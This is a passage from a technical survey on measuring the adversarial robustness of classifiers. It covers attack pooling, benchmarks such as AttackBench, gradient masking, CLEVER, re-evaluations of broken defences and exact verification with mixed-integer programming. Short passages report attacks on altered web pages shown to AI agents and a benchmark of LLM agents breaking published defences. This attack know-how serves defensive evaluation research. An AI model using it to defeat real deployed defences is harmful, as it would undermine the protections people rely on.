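Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and shows how much single attacks can overestimate robustness. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 inputs and fails on the rest, every attack alone leaves 99% robust accuracy, while the pool leaves 0%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, and Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pool. AutoAttack's results on a well-known CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples are consistent with this. Its four attacks leave 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% robust accuracy on their own and 44.04% together.

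Adding an attack C to a pool P can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged:

d_{P+C}(x) = min( d_P(x), d_C(x) ) ≤ d_P(x)

Since neither distance on the right can be below d*(x), the new distance can't be either. This holds for every input, so the estimated robust accuracy can't rise at any ε. Goodfellow points out that n random restarts of one attack also form a pool of n attacks, so the same argument covers them.

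The argument relies on the existing attacks keeping their own query budgets, because the pool can get worse if the new attack takes queries from them. It also relies on the classifier giving the same answer each time. With a randomised classifier, the example that looked best during the search may fail on a second try, and Goodfellow suggests choosing the example that does best on average over several calls.

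The diversity of the attacks matters more than their number. For example, Carlini and colleagues note that running both PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM) adds little, because the two are nearly identical apart from PGD's random first step.

### Scoring an attack against the pool

The full curve of robust accuracy against radius can distinguish attacks A and B, which robust accuracy at one radius could not. For an attack a, let ρ_a(ε) be the share of test inputs x that the model classifies correctly and for which d_a(x) > ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve.

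The curve can also show that an attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until robust accuracy reaches zero, because an attack with no limit on the change can always turn the input into an example of another class. If robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack is likely to be flawed. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attack can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

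Cinà and colleagues turn the curve into a score for their benchmark AttackBench. They form a pool a* from every attack in the benchmark and let ε₀ be the smallest radius at which the pool's curve reaches zero. The attack's local optimality on one model is

(ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under ρ_a) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under ρ_a*)

where both areas run from 0 to ε₀, and ρ(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy. The score is 1 if the attack's curve coincides with the pool's and 0 if the attack finds nothing closer than ε₀. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over several models.

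In the three-input example, ε₀ is 0.20, and the area under a curve is the average distance, counting every distance above 0.20 as 0.20. The areas are 0.167 for A, 0.193 for B and 0.160 for the pool. A therefore scores (0.200 − 0.167) / (0.200 − 0.160), or 83%, and B scores 17%, although the two attacks looked equally strong at ε = 0.19.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attack inventors' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 models with the whole test set and four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. Each implementation ran with its default settings, apart from a few changes to fit the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

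The CIFAR-10 scores differ widely within every norm:

| Norm | Highest global score | One of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 25.6% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | BIM in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 22.6% |
| L∞ | APGD aimed at several classes, 97.6% | BB in Foolbox, 32% |

PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the penalty for failing to fool the classifier as it runs, ranks first in L1 and last in L0. An attack's strength also varies between models. Under L1, the original implementation of targeted APGD scores 97% on one adversarially trained model and 68% on another. No attack reaches 100% in any norm on either dataset, so even the best one misses closer adversarial examples that others find.

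Nearly all the high-ranking attacks normalise or project the gradient, as FMN does. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different distances, which may be the most worrying result for anyone who uses a library attack as an oracle. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scores 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. On one adversarially trained model, the scores are 97% and 3%. Cinà and colleagues trace the difference to the default number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in the toolbox. The extra starts use up the passes at each radius, so the search over ε ends before it reaches the smaller radii. More starts should strengthen the attack, but with a fixed budget they can make its distances much worse. The toolbox's low score was measured with the default five starts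 and 2,000 passes, and a larger budget might close much of the gap.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scores only 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. This is probably because the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The two versions score about the same on CIFAR-10, so a test on that dataset would not have revealed the problem.

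Other differences are easier to overlook. Some implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and of FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, compute the gradients of two scores in separate backward passes when one would do, so they can take fewer steps within the same budget. Several implementations crash on particular inputs. Brendel and colleagues (2019) introduced the BB attack, which in their tests found L0 and L1 adversarial examples up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than earlier attacks did. In AttackBench, however, the Foolbox version of BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L2, even with no limit on the distance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, warns that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a stronger one.

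### Dividing a budget among attacks

If no single attack is best, evaluators have to choose which ones to combine and how long to run each. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, treats this as an allocation problem. Its attack frontier is the robust-accuracy curve obtained by keeping the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each input. Each of the pool's seven algorithms has an ordinary run, runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes and, where it supports them, five random restarts. Every run may use up to 1,000 passes.

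Running everything is expensive, so they look for a cheaper ensemble whose curve stays close to the frontier. They measure closeness with AttackBench's score, averaged over models, and build the ensemble greedily:

1. Start with no passes assigned to any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its budget to a higher level, in units of 100 passes up to 1,000.
3. Compute how much each change would raise the average score, and divide the gain by the number of extra passes.
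4. Make the change with the highest gain per pass, and repeat until the total budget is used up or no change helps.

A change that adds 2 points for 100 passes therefore comes before one that adds 5 points for 500. The method doesn't guarantee the best allocation, but it never takes passes away, so the 8,000-pass ensemble extends the 4,000-pass one, and the 12,000-pass ensemble extends both. A user can start with the smallest and extend the same runs later. Under L∞, the smallest ensemble allocates 2,400 passes to APGD_min with the DLR loss and its restarts, 800 to APGD_min with cross-entropy and 800 to FMN. PDPGD gets no passes until the budget reaches 12,000.

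Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 of these models and tested them on the other 13. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations carried over well to new models.

They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences, both by the score for the whole curve and by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual radius. The table counts the defences on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

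| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 passes | Usual radius: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| L2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| L∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

The clearest gain is in L2, where the largest ensemble gives a robust accuracy at the usual radius that is 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble gives 15.5% and AutoAttack gives 20.3%. In L∞, AutoAttack is still stronger by 0.2 points on average at its own radius, and it uses at most 6,691 passes per input, compared with the ensemble's 12,000. AutoAttack is therefore still a good choice when only that one L∞ figure is needed, but the ensembles are more attractive for a whole curve.

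Comparing at a single radius puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because the greedy method optimises the whole curve, as Scionis and colleagues note. The whole-curve score favours the ensembles, since it measures closeness to a frontier made by the same pool of attacks that supplies them. That pool lacks FAB and Square Attack, two of AutoAttack's members. The differences in this score are also small. At 12,000 passes, the ensembles average 98.9% in L1 and about 99.6% in L2 and L∞.

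### Rankings that depend on the radius and the norm

Curves matter for comparing classifiers as well as attacks, because the curves of two classifiers can cross, and their ranking then depends on the radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten radii. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two.

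One of their examples compares a model trained against L∞ changes with a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. Under AutoAttack at the usual L2 radius of 0.5, the first has 71.1% robust accuracy and the second has 58.9%, but the order reverses at larger radii. Under L∞, they observed only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the usual radius.

A defence frontier allows defences to be ranked without choosing a radius. For each input, the frontier takes the largest distance that any of the models achieves against the attack ensemble. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier's. In L2, the model trained against three norms scores 60.4% and the other model 59.5%, although the first was 12 points behind at the usual radius.

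The index replaces the choice of a radius with an average over all radii up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, but averaging is also a choice. A user who worries only about tiny changes may prefer the model that does better at small radii, and at the largest radii some changes may alter the true class of the image. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

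Every index still depends on the norm. The best CIFAR-10 model under L∞ ranks 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A model trained against L1 changes ranks first under L1 and third under both L0 and L2, but 16th under L∞.

### Optimal within the pool

In both studies, "optimal" means equal to the best result in the pool. Neither score uses the true boundary distance, so the pool would still score 100% if every distance in it were twice d*(x).

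A new attack can therefore change the scores of the old ones. Suppose that attack C joins A and B and returns 0.30, 0.30 and 0.12 for the same three inputs. The pool's distances become 0.10, 0.18 and 0.12, and ε₀ drops to 0.18. A's score falls from 83% to 57% and B's from 17% to zero. Scionis and colleagues release a fixed pool so that everyone can measure new defences against the same frontier. This makes the scores comparable but doesn't bring the pool's distances any closer to the true ones. They also warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

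The same limit applies to a proposed shortcut for comparing two defences. Suppose the established defence has a known curve at 12,000 passes, and the new one already has a lower curve at 4,000. Further passes can only lower the new curve, so the user can reject the new defence and skip the remaining 8,000. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound. An attack outside the pool could push it below the new one's, and the user would then have rejected the more robust model.

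## When does an attack fail although adversarial examples exist nearby?

Pooling attacks helps when they fail on different inputs, but not when a single property of the classifier makes them all fail. The best-known such property is gradient masking, in which the classifier's gradients don't help an attack find the adversarial examples that exist. Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* lists several ways this can happen: the gradient may be too small, be too noisy, or point in the wrong direction. A defender may cause any of these on purpose or without noticing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

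### One boundary, three useless gradients

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the score is s(x) = 0.5 − x. The classifier chooses class A if the score is zero or positive and class B if it is negative. For the input x = 0.25, class B begins just above 0.5, so d*(x) = 0.25. The slope of the score is −1 everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope easily finds an adversarial example.

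Two changes to the score make the slope useless without changing the class of any input:

- Quantisation: the classifier first rounds x up to the next tenth. Inputs up to 0.5 still round to 0.5 or less, and larger inputs round to 0.6 or more. The score is now a staircase, with a slope of zero between the jumps.
- Saturation: the classifier multiplies the score by 1,000 and converts it into a probability for class A. At x = 0.25 this probability is so close to 1 that the slope of the cross-entropy loss is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

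In both cases d*(x) is still 0.25. But PGD started at x never moves, whatever the value of ε, so d_A(x) is infinite.

Croce and Hein found saturation of this kind in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy had little effect until they divided the scores by a constant. The model's robust accuracy is 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under AutoAttack.

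Randomness is a third mechanism. Some defences resize or otherwise alter each input at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from call to call. Suppose the slope is −11 or +9 with equal probability. The average is −1, but half of the measurements point away from the boundary. Averaging 400 measurements gives the right sign about 98% of the time, but requires 400 times as many gradient computations.

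An attack can also estimate the slope without gradients by comparing the scores of two nearby inputs. On the staircase, the scores at 0.15 and 0.35 are 0.3 and 0.1, which gives the correct slope of −1. But the scores at 0.24 and 0.26 are equal, because both inputs round up to 0.3. Masking can therefore also defeat a gradient-free attack that compares only inputs very close together.

### Classifiers that have no gradients

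Decision trees produce such staircases by design. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and other tree-based classifiers that detect phishing addresses and network intrusions. They measured robustness as the average accuracy under attack as ε rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature.

ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the loss, can miss adversarial examples for tree ensembles such as XGBoost. A small change to one feature usually leaves the input in the same leaf of every tree, so ZOO measures a difference of zero and its steps are close to random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack, 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack. On one of the intrusion datasets, it was 0.886 under ZOO and 0.299 under Square Attack.

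On the phishing data, raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's score unchanged. ZOO also had a larger query budget than Square Attack on this dataset, with 980 queries at each radius compared with 150. The results come from single runs on 300 test examples.

Square Attack showed that ZOO's result was wrong for the stated threat model, but the low scores don't show that a phisher could exploit the weakness. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values each. A change of 0.3 standard deviations is too small to turn one such value into another, so the altered inputs don't correspond to any real web address.

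### Adversarial risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the error in an attack-based measurement a name and a formula. For an input x with label y, let ℓ(x′, y) be the loss at x′, and let A(x) be the input that attack A returns. Then, averaging over the data:

- adversarial risk: L = average of the largest ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x
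- surrogate risk: L̂(A) = average of ℓ(A(x), y)
- obscurity to A: L − L̂(A)

Obscurity can't be negative, because the adversarial risk uses the maximum loss over a set of points that includes A(x). If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, obscurity is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack, even though a misclassified input exists within ε. If the only test input is x = 0.25, which belongs to class A, and ε is 0.3, the quantised classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 and a surrogate risk of 0 under PGD, so its obscurity is 1.

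Computing obscurity exactly would require the true adversarial risk, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues re-created the evaluations of five published defences and then ran different attacks on them. In the table, ε is an L∞ radius in brightness levels out of 255:

| Defence | Dataset and ε | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under a different attack | Obscurity |
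|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% | over 65 points |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | below 47% | over 0 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | below 1% | over 35 points |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image toward more probable ones before classification. Gradients vanish through the long optimisation this requires. Uesato and colleagues attacked it with SPSA, which instead estimates a direction from finite changes to the input. SPSA needs a lot of computation against this defence, and they point out that an even longer run might find more adversarial examples.

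The denoiser, a neural network placed in front of the classifier, has usable gradients, so its 75 points have a different cause. The original evaluation computed adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and then fed them to the defended one. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. High obscurity can therefore come from attacking the wrong function as well as from masked gradients.

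An attack can also fail against a detector although adversarial examples that evade it exist nearby. One generative model flagged 99.7% of adversarial examples as improbable images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. When the attack also optimised for high probability under the model, the model flagged none of the resulting examples at the same threshold.

The adversarially trained network was the exception. SPSA was weaker than PGD against it, leaving its accuracy at 51% rather than 47%, and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of the images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", since a third attack might do better than both.

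### When the measuring attack is also the training target

Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. It would ideally minimise the adversarial risk L, but it can only minimise the surrogate risk against the attack it uses. Rearranging the definition of obscurity gives

L̂(A) = L − obscurity to A

Training can therefore succeed either by making the network more robust or by making its adversarial examples harder for attack A to find. An evaluation that reuses attack A can't distinguish between the two.

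Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, observed this on LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits. They compared two attacks. The first was the L-BFGS attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used. The second, which was their own, restricts the search to the region around the input where the network is linear, and finds the nearest adversarial example there by linear programming. They then continued training the network for two rounds with examples from one attack or the other. The table gives the share of test digits for which each attack found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 20 brightness levels:

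| Network | L-BFGS | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on adversarial examples found by L-BFGS removed a quarter of the network's robustness failures as measured with L-BFGS, but less than 3% as measured with linear programming. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the algorithm that supplied its adversarial examples. Training on linear-programming examples reduced failures by 30% as measured with linear programming and 15% as measured with L-BFGS, so the gain again looked larger under the attack used for training.

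A weak attack can miss many adversarial examples that a stronger one finds. On the original network, the fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test digits, while linear programming found one for 715.

Training against fast single-step attacks is especially risky. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training led to gradient masking unless the attack started from a random point. The network learns a loss surface on which a single step along the gradient fails to find an adversarial example, even though some remain nearby.

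*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence weakens the attack used in training, the network is never trained on the adversarial examples it needs to become robust.

### CLEVER: a score without an attack

To separate the measurement from any particular attack, Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on d*(x). Let c be the predicted class and let g_j = z_c − z_j be its lead over class j. Let L_j be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Moving a distance r inside this ball can reduce the lead by at most L_j · r, so the class can't change as long as the distance is below

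min( g_j(x) / L_j , R ) for every other class j

For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, and the smallest of these values is the exact boundary distance if R is large enough. For a network, finding L_j is another hard optimisation problem, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the norm of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
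2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest values and take its upper end as the estimate of L_j.
4. Divide g_j(x) by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The fit is needed because the largest sampled value is probably below the true maximum. Extreme-value theory shows that, under certain conditions, the maximum of many independent samples follows one of three types of distribution. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end, so it is a natural choice for gradients of bounded size. For nearly all the images, statistical tests on the sampled maxima did not reject this choice. With these settings, CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients for each rival class.

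On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score in L2 was 0.072, while the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195. These averages are in the right order for a lower and an upper bound, but for some individual images the order was reversed. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the target, the score was larger than the distance found by the attack for 25% of the images. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for 4%. In these cases the score is not a lower bound, because the attack found an adversarial example closer than the score allows. Weng and colleagues describe the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small.

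Goodfellow objects that gradient masking defeats CLEVER just as it defeats an attack. On the staircase classifier, every sampled slope is zero, so the estimate of L_j is zero and the score equals R, however large the user sets R. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp avoids this restriction. If the ramps take up a billionth of the line, 512,000 random samples have about a 0.05% chance of hitting one.

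Goodfellow adds that rounding turns every non-constant function on a computer into a step function, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this distorts its result. A user who sees a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed, so Goodfellow cautions against treating an estimate of a bound as a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network processes its inputs. CLEVER uses raw scores instead of probabilities, which avoids one kind of saturation, and some of its random samples are likely to fall outside any small masked region. When computing gradients, the designer can treat a known step such as rounding as if it left the input unchanged.

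The test used an ImageNet network and 100 images. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither masking step raised it.

This answers the objection for masks that the user knows about, but Goodfellow was mainly worried about unknown ones. Even for a known mask, the repaired score may not be a lower bound on the true distance. In the staircase example, the input 0.51 is in class B. The classifier rounds it up to 0.6, where class B leads by 0.1. If the gradient calculation ignores the rounding, the slope is 1 and CLEVER returns 0.1. But the input 0.5 is in class A, so the true distance is 0.01.

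CLEVER is still used, though not always to measure robustness. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) adapts it to predict how much computation an attack on an object detector will need.

### Three rounds of re-evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None had certificates, and all were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the threat model originally specified for each defence.

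The attacks reduced four of the seven defences that obfuscated their gradients to 0% accuracy, and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. For three of the seven, these figures leave out the adversarial training that the original papers had added. The 9% was for PixelDefend, and another group using a different attack got nearly the same figure. The two defences that didn't obfuscate their gradients, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15%.

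Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. Single-step attacks may beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks may beat gradient-based ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. These signs show that something is wrong with the search, but the cause may be simpler than masking. Rajhans and Khawarev found that a single-step attack beat PGD on a neural network and traced this to PGD's step size. Ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1, while the single step could move it by the whole radius, which was up to 0.3.

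Croce and Hein thought that evaluations kept failing because someone had to tune the attacks by hand for every new defence, so they built AutoAttack from four attacks with settings fixed in advance. They ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, which differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy was lower than reported every time, and by more than 10 points in seven.

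One of the models keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its scores can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB, which follows gradients, did not reduce the model's ordinary accuracy of 79.28%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

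By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 such defences from major conferences and defeated all of them with existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, or used a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser could fail to find an adversarial example, so the problem goes beyond gradient masking.

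The re-evaluators chose which defences to test, so these counts don't estimate how often defences fail in general. But the defences had passed peer review, and most came with evidence of robustness that looked convincing at the time.

Adversarial training has held up best, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection outside the threat model used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It can also suffer from masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing framework, cites work that traces inflated results for TRADES, a popular variant, to masking under certain training settings.

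### Purification with diffusion models

Much of the recent dispute is about diffusion purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. The defence adds noise to an input, then uses the model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change with it. Attacks on this defence face two of the earlier difficulties at once, because the process is random and gradients have to pass through many steps.

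DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this figure came from AutoAttack with estimated gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several later studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences because of masked gradients, and one in which PGD with averaged gradients worked better. A standard test can therefore fail on a type of defence its designers didn't consider.

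*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that different attacks on a diffusion purifier can give very different results. One attack left 69% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, although an earlier attack by other researchers had left only 42.15% at 4/255. A larger radius can only make an attack easier, so the first attack must have missed adversarial examples. A third attack computed gradients through the entire defence and gave a worst-case accuracy estimate of 14.1% after 100 iterations. It took two days on two high-end processors.

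The lowest figure also needs some caution because, as *Keep It Real* notes, a random purifier sometimes causes errors on images that are usually classified correctly. If this happened on 1% of calls, 100 independent calls would produce at least one error for 63% of images without any attack. An evaluation that counts one wrong answer as a success would then make the defence look too weak. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) therefore combines exact gradients with repeated checks of each adversarial example. Its memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps.

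Simple defences also fail this way outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied altered web pages shown to AI agents. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide, but the drops are much larger.

### Can software find the right attack?

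Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could do this, by giving AI agents the code of published defences and asking them to find adversarial examples. One agent defeated 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%.

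Agents' success on exercises was therefore a poor predictor of their success on research code, which is often untidy. The results are from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. Even then, agents could defeat some real defences without a person designing the attack. An agent's failure does not prove that a defence is robust, because a heuristic search can miss adversarial examples that exist.

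## How far are attack distances from the true minimum?

Measuring how far an attack overshoots requires the true boundary distance d*(x). For a small ReLU network, a solver can compute this distance by treating the network as a system of constraints. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes MIPVerify, a tool that does this. Marro and Lombardi later used MIPVerify to check heuristic attacks.

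### One ReLU unit as linear constraints

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums, which are linear, and then replaces negative values with zero, which is not a linear step. Let t be the input of one unit and v = max(t, 0) its output, and suppose that t always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and write the unit as

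v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ t − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the condition v ≤ u·a becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and v ≥ t then requires t ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last condition becomes v ≤ t, so v = t, and v ≥ 0 then requires t ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (t, v) that the unit can produce.

For the L∞ distance, the program needs one more variable, e:

minimise e subject to e ≥ x′_j − x_j and e ≥ x_j − x′_j for every pixel j

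The other constraints are those for the units, the permitted pixel range, and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the current class. At the minimum, e equals the largest change to any pixel. Minimizing the L1 distance instead requires one such variable per pixel. Minimizing the L2 distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver.

### How the solver finds the minimum

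Once every binary variable has a value, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve quickly. But m units have 2^m combinations of values, so the solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying them all. It first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1. This allows some outputs that the network can't produce, so the resulting distance is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then picks a unit whose a is a fraction, solves the problem again with a = 0 and with a = 1, and repeats this in each branch. Any real adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound, and it can discard every branch whose lower bound is higher. When the smallest lower bound among the remaining branches equals the best upper bound, that value is the exact minimum distance.

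Suppose the input is a single number p between 0 and 5, starting at 0. One unit computes v = max(p − 2, 0), and the class changes when v reaches 1, so the true distance is 3. The value p − 2 ranges from l = −2 to u = 3. If a can be a fraction, these relaxed constraints allow v to be as large as 0.6p. They therefore allow v = 1 at p = 1.67, with a = 1/3, which gives a first lower bound of 1.67 on the distance. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1. If a = 0, v is always 0 and the class never changes. If a = 1, v equals p − 2, which reaches 1 at p = 3. No branches are left, so the distance is exactly 3.

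Good bounds avoid most of the computation, because a unit needs no binary variable if it is always on (l is at least 0) or always off (u is at most 0). MIPVerify first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of a unit's inputs as if they were independent. It then solves linear programs for tighter bounds only for units that could still be either on or off.

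On one MNIST network with 4,804 units, about 121 per image remained undecided at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and an average check took 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. The encoding also affects the time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the first network with a single symmetric bound, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

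### Why no solver is fast on every network

To prove that finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, Marro and Lombardi use a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D). Given any such formula, one can build a classifier as follows:

1. The inputs are the points of a unit cube with one coordinate per variable, and x is the centre, (½, …, ½). With ε = ½, the L∞ ball around x is the whole cube.
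2. A coordinate above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false". Two ReLU units turn a coordinate p into 1 or 0 by computing (max(p − ½, 0) − max(p − ½ − μ, 0)) / μ, where μ is the smallest gap between two possible values.
3. More units evaluate the formula. For values of 0 and 1, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max(a + b − 1, 0), and "a or b" is 1 − max(1 − a − b, 0).
4. The centre gets class 0. Every other point gets class 1 if its values make the formula true, and class 0 otherwise.

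An adversarial example for x exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast attack that never missed would therefore solve 3SAT and, with it, every other problem in NP. (Marro and Lombardi build their gates from step functions. The "or" gate printed in the paper returns 1 even for two false inputs, but the one above can replace it without affecting the proof.)

The problem belongs to NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed adversarial example. The complementary problem of proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness. This formalizes the difference between an attack's "not robust" and "robust" answers.

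Approximating the minimum distance is also hard in the worst case. In the construction above, d*(x) is at most ½ if the formula has a solution and infinite if it has none. An algorithm that always came within some finite factor of d*(x) would distinguish these cases and therefore solve 3SAT. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest L1 change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

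These theorems concern networks built to be difficult. How close attacks come on trained networks is an empirical question.

### Early comparisons

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with exact distances on a network of about 20,000 weights. The paper used ten MNIST digits and targeted each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. Each search used Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, to bisect the radius to a precision of 0.001.

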